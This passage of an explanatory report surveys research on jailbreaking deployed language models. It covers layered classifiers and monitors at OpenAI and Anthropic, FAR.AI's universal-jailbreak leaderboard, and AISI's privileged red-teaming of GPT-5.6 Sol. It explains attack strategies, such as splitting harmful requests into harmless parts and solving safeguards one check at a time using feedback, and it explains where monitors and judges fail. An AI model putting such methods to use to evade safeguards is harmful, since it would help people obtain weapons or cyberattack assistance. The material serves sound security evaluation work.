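Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that this lack of clear limits makes progress much harder to achieve and to measure. Much of the earlier research on attacks was on image classifiers. A typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and the attack succeeded if the classifier then gave the wrong label. For some defences, researchers could prove that no permitted change would alter the label. Rando and colleagues say this narrow problem is still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

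No comparable limit suits jailbreaks. A small change to a picture of a cat does not change its correct label. But developers want a language model never to produce certain content, whatever the input, so any text is a possible attack. Yet if every prompt that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, so does a request to repeat a harmful sentence that the user has already written. Researchers also have no formal definition of harm, which is one reason for the unclear rules that complicated the experiments on longer reasoning.

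Finding the worst-case input is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. Gradient attacks reliably outperformed people against image classifiers, but when Rando and colleagues wrote, people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models. A defence that withstands every automated search may therefore still fail against a person. Defences for language models are also harder to base on known principles. Most train the model on known attacks or add filters, and Rando and colleagues say that nobody can formally quantify the security these provide.

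Using language models as judges creates a further problem, because a defence may miss the same harmful answers as the judge. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful answers, and a developer uses the same judge to filter the model's output. The filter blocks the other 80%. Testers who score the remaining answers with that judge will report an attack success rate of zero, even though a fifth of the harmful answers get through. With commercial models, testers may also be unable to repeat an experiment because the company has changed the system without announcing it.

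Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand attacks scientifically work on small, exactly defined problems. Adversarial arithmetic partly fits this description, since its answers are undisputed and need no judge, but it does not limit the length of the inserted text. A limit of ten tokens would define the problem much more precisely, though there would still be far too many possible insertions to test one by one.

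Rando and colleagues also consider several objections to their argument. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from artificial exercises to real security. This describes the change fairly, but it doesn't make results any easier to measure. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. "Cat" is sometimes the correct output of an image classifier, so a defence has to distinguish real cats from attacks, whereas a chatbot should never give instructions for making explosives. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own. Their answer is strongest when the dangerous knowledge is spread over many ordinary facts. The objection is stronger when a single output is plainly harmful, which is also the case in which Ball and colleagues say filtering is easy.

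Some researchers think it may be enough to surround a model with several safeguards that together make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that these safeguards have protected users, but worry that complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from finding serious weaknesses before criminals do.

The remaining reply is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may fail less often on average, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case. Later figures that count only single attempts can't show whether the worst case has improved. The 0.39% success rate reported earlier for hidden instructions against Claude Mythos Preview would rise to 54% within 200 independent attempts if every test case carried the same risk, but would barely rise if a few cases accounted for all the successes.

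## Evidence from deployed models

Most of the attacks described so far targeted a model on its own. Customers of a commercial service reach the model through other programs, which can block a request, cut off an answer or suspend an account. An attacker has to get past these programs too, so a service can be much harder to break than the model inside it.

### What a service adds to a model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the programs that monitor the GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which is Sol. A fast classifier checks every conversation for topics related to cyberattacks or to biological and chemical weapons. If it flags a conversation, a slower model compares the response with OpenAI's rules and blocks it if the risk is too high. For the riskiest uses of Sol, another classifier reads the model's internal activations as the model writes. If it finds signs of a harmful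 answer, the service stops sending text to the user until a separate check has cleared it.

OpenAI seems to have improved these programs more than the model itself. In tests without them, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and its rate of safe responses to severe biological requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. But OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. They also block some legitimate users, who can retry with a less capable model.

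Layers of defense help most when they fail on different inputs. If the model and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of all attacks get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. OpenAI says it trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers for this reason.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the monitor has many chances to catch one. If each of ten harmful exchanges had an independent 20% chance of getting past the monitor, all ten would do so about once in ten million tries. A universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, removes this protection because if it gets one exchange past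 the monitor, it will probably get the next one past too.

Suspending accounts makes failed attempts expensive. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, c the cost of an attempt, b the chance that a failure leads to a suspension, and A the cost of a new account. The attacker makes 1/q attempts on average before succeeding, so the expected cost of the first success is

[c + (1 − q)bA] / q

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.2% and costs one cent. Without suspensions, the attacker spends $5 on average to get one success. If one failure in twenty leads to a suspension and a new account costs $10, the average rises to about $255. Suspensions therefore make the attack about fifty times as expensive, even though the model is just as easy to fool.

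A provider can also change its service quickly. OpenAI says that it reproduces each jailbreak people report, blocks it and tests again. A jailbreak that cost an attacker $255 may therefore stop working within days, but only if someone notices it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filters hold up against people who could earn money by breaking them. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that could help a non-expert make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

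The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers added translated, reworded and jailbroken versions. They used these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Without the permitted categories, the classifiers would have blocked too many harmless requests.

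Users see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to judge it before it is complete. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In one version of the training, the score after t tokens is the highest estimate so far:

score(t) = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

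This matches how the service works, since a harmless ending can't undo a block in the middle. It also means a long harmless answer has more chances than a short one to set off the classifier by mistake.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No one got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and no one got more than six with a similar level of detail to that model. Participants extracted some harmful information but found no method that worked reliably across the questions.

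The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a mistake in the surrounding software, which had sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. They did not count this against the classifiers. But a criminal could still exploit such a mistake, so testers need to attack the whole service as well as its parts.

The prototype refused many more requests than later versions. The researchers then trained new classifiers, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

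These drawbacks are small, but they were measured on the Haiku classifiers, whereas the participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype. The study therefore gives good reason to think that strong protection can come with only small drawbacks, but it does not demonstrate both in the same system.

Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its researchers have since published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which they describe as efficient enough for production. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) cite this successor in *AI Security Leaderboard* when recommending monitors that read a model's internal activations. Such monitors can be harder to evade than text-only filters because they use the model's own processing of what it is writing.

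### The same attacks on four services

In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, tried the same attacks on services from four developers. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published research and online communities, which a program could combine into more than 100 million attacks. The program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

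The random search is a form of rejection sampling in which a program, rather than an attacker model, proposes the attacks. The researchers first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those too, they ran it on the domain's full set of 72 and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

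| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

In total, the researchers found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of those from the random search. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also exposed. Random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on the older Grok 4.3, so a newer model isn't always better defended. F5 (2026), which sells security products, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5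 last in its August ranking.

The costs of $58 and $278 are the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, gives an even lower cost of $24 for Grok's cyber domain. This measure can make a service look cheaper to break than it is, because it counts minor variations on one attack as separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a single jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicates. On this second measure, Grok's cyber domain costs $206, more than any other domain in which they broke Grok. Both measures rank the four models in the same order, but the prices vary so much that they are useful only for comparison. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

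The automated judges probably missed some successes. When people checked 600 answers, the judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. If the judges miss the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that works on every request will score about 76%, barely above the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

In biology, the judges missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% and fail the test. The judges may do better on the clearest successes, since the researchers found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But finding none on Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that the model is safe in this domain.

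### What no successes in 1,000 attempts can show

If about 0.3% of possible attacks are universal jailbreaks, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 5% chance that 1,000 random attacks include none, since 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the search samples evenly from 100 million attacks, that rate means 300,000 universal jailbreaks. If the tests recognise a universal jailbreak only with probability d, the limit rises to about 0.3%/d, or 0.6% when they miss half.

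The estimated cost of more than $14,000 depends on the same kind of calculation. Timm and colleagues report the same minimum for every model and domain in which they found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The figure therefore reflects the size of their search more than how well a particular service resists attack, and someone with a better method could spend much less.

The 0.3% limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same set. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, although they say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that an automated attack needing only black-box access had got past deployed classifiers and produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

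### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding security flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI published these findings in its system card. AISI's blog listed no separate report as of late November 2026.

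OpenAI had given AISI access that an ordinary attacker lacks: testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. OpenAI replied to the findings that it had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI reported, and that it will continue testing the model with AISI. It accepts that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. AISI expects further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

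OpenAI's automated search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The company tested the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model succeeded on 10.0%, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. As in the hardening experiments, the final result is for an attack the developer already knew about, and AISI's testers found other attacks.

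The difference between 83.0% and 83.6% suggests that this jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. Timm and colleagues cite a May 2026 paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as evidence that the loss of ability from jailbreaks disappears as models become more capable.

### Why the two tests disagree

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found some in every round of testing. These findings are compatible, partly because FAR.AI used attacks fixed in advance, whereas AISI's testers could improve theirs using what they learned about the safeguards. FAR.AI also tested the model after its release, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks AISI had reported. The tasks differed too, since FAR.AI scored written answers, while AISI's jailbreaks also worked on long tasks that involve tool use.

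Attackers can find a working attack in far fewer attempts if they see the result of each safeguard separately. Suppose an attack has to pass five checks, and one option in ten works for each. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded needs 100,000 attempts on average to find a working combination. An attacker who sees the result of each check can solve them one at a time in about 50 attempts.

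The few hours AISI needed are therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take. But testing with privileged access is useful because it can expose weaknesses that outsiders might eventually find with a longer search. FAR.AI's results are more informative about someone who tries ready-made attacks and moves to another service when those fail. Such a person would have failed with GPT-5.6 Sol but quickly succeeded with Grok 4.5.

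The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 with fixed attacks and found no universal jailbreak. The updates may have helped, but the same attacks might also have failed against the version AISI broke.

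In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Davies reported that his team at AISI had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, but that developers' safety work had made this much harder. A test of only whether a jailbreak exists would not show this progress.

### Deciding which jailbreaks matter most

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks that bypass cyber safeguards. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors:

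- Capability gain is the new or restricted ability that the jailbreak unlocks.
- Capability scope is how broad or powerful that ability is.
- Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- Ease of discovery is how easily other people can find and reproduce it.

The forum is testing the framework on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026.

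The framework would rate a jailbreak that produces a rude joke very differently from one that helps someone break into a bank, a difference that a success rate alone doesn't capture. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score highly for capability gain and scope, because they worked on long cyber tasks. How to score their ease of discovery is less clear, because AISI developed them in only hours but with information that outsiders don't have. To compare such scores fairly, assessors would need to state what access they assumed.

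Authorities can also restrict access to a whole model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that the US government had lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5, and users around the world regained access the next day. Taking a model out of service stops attacks through that service but also stops all legitimate use. Restored access is not in itself evidence that the model had become more robust, since a government may lift restrictions for other reasons.

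### Jailbreaks that no one reports

Someone who wants to misuse a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, because the provider will try to block any jailbreak it learns about. Even a large reward for reporting it may not change this if the jailbreak is worth more to its owner. The number of published jailbreaks is therefore only a minimum for the number that exist. A service with no published jailbreaks may be robust, or attackers may have found some and kept them secret.

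The people who publish results also have their own interests. Anthropic's researchers tested the company's own classifiers, and OpenAI decided how to describe AISI's findings. OpenAI included results that reflect badly on its safeguards, which makes its account more credible, but it kept its full safeguards report private. FAR.AI doesn't sell a competing model, but it promotes its own security standard. It shares the details of its successful attacks only with governments, developers and established security researchers, which is sensible but makes the results harder for others to check.

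If several teams compared the jailbreaks they found, they could roughly estimate how many remain. If two teams each found 20 and 10 were the same, the first team would have found half of the second team's jailbreaks. This suggests that it found about half of all jailbreaks, so there are about 40 in total. If only one was the same, the same reasoning gives about 400. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. OpenAI received reports from AISI and four private testing organisations, so it may have enough information to try this. Outsiders don't have that information because the details are secret.

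Even a complete list of jailbreaks wouldn't show how much harm they cause. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant to the harmful request, but not whether they were accurate or would help someone carry out an attack. A confidently wrong answer could count as a success in their tests and still be useless to a criminal. The tests also can't measure how many people try jailbreaks on real services, or how many give up after a few refusals.
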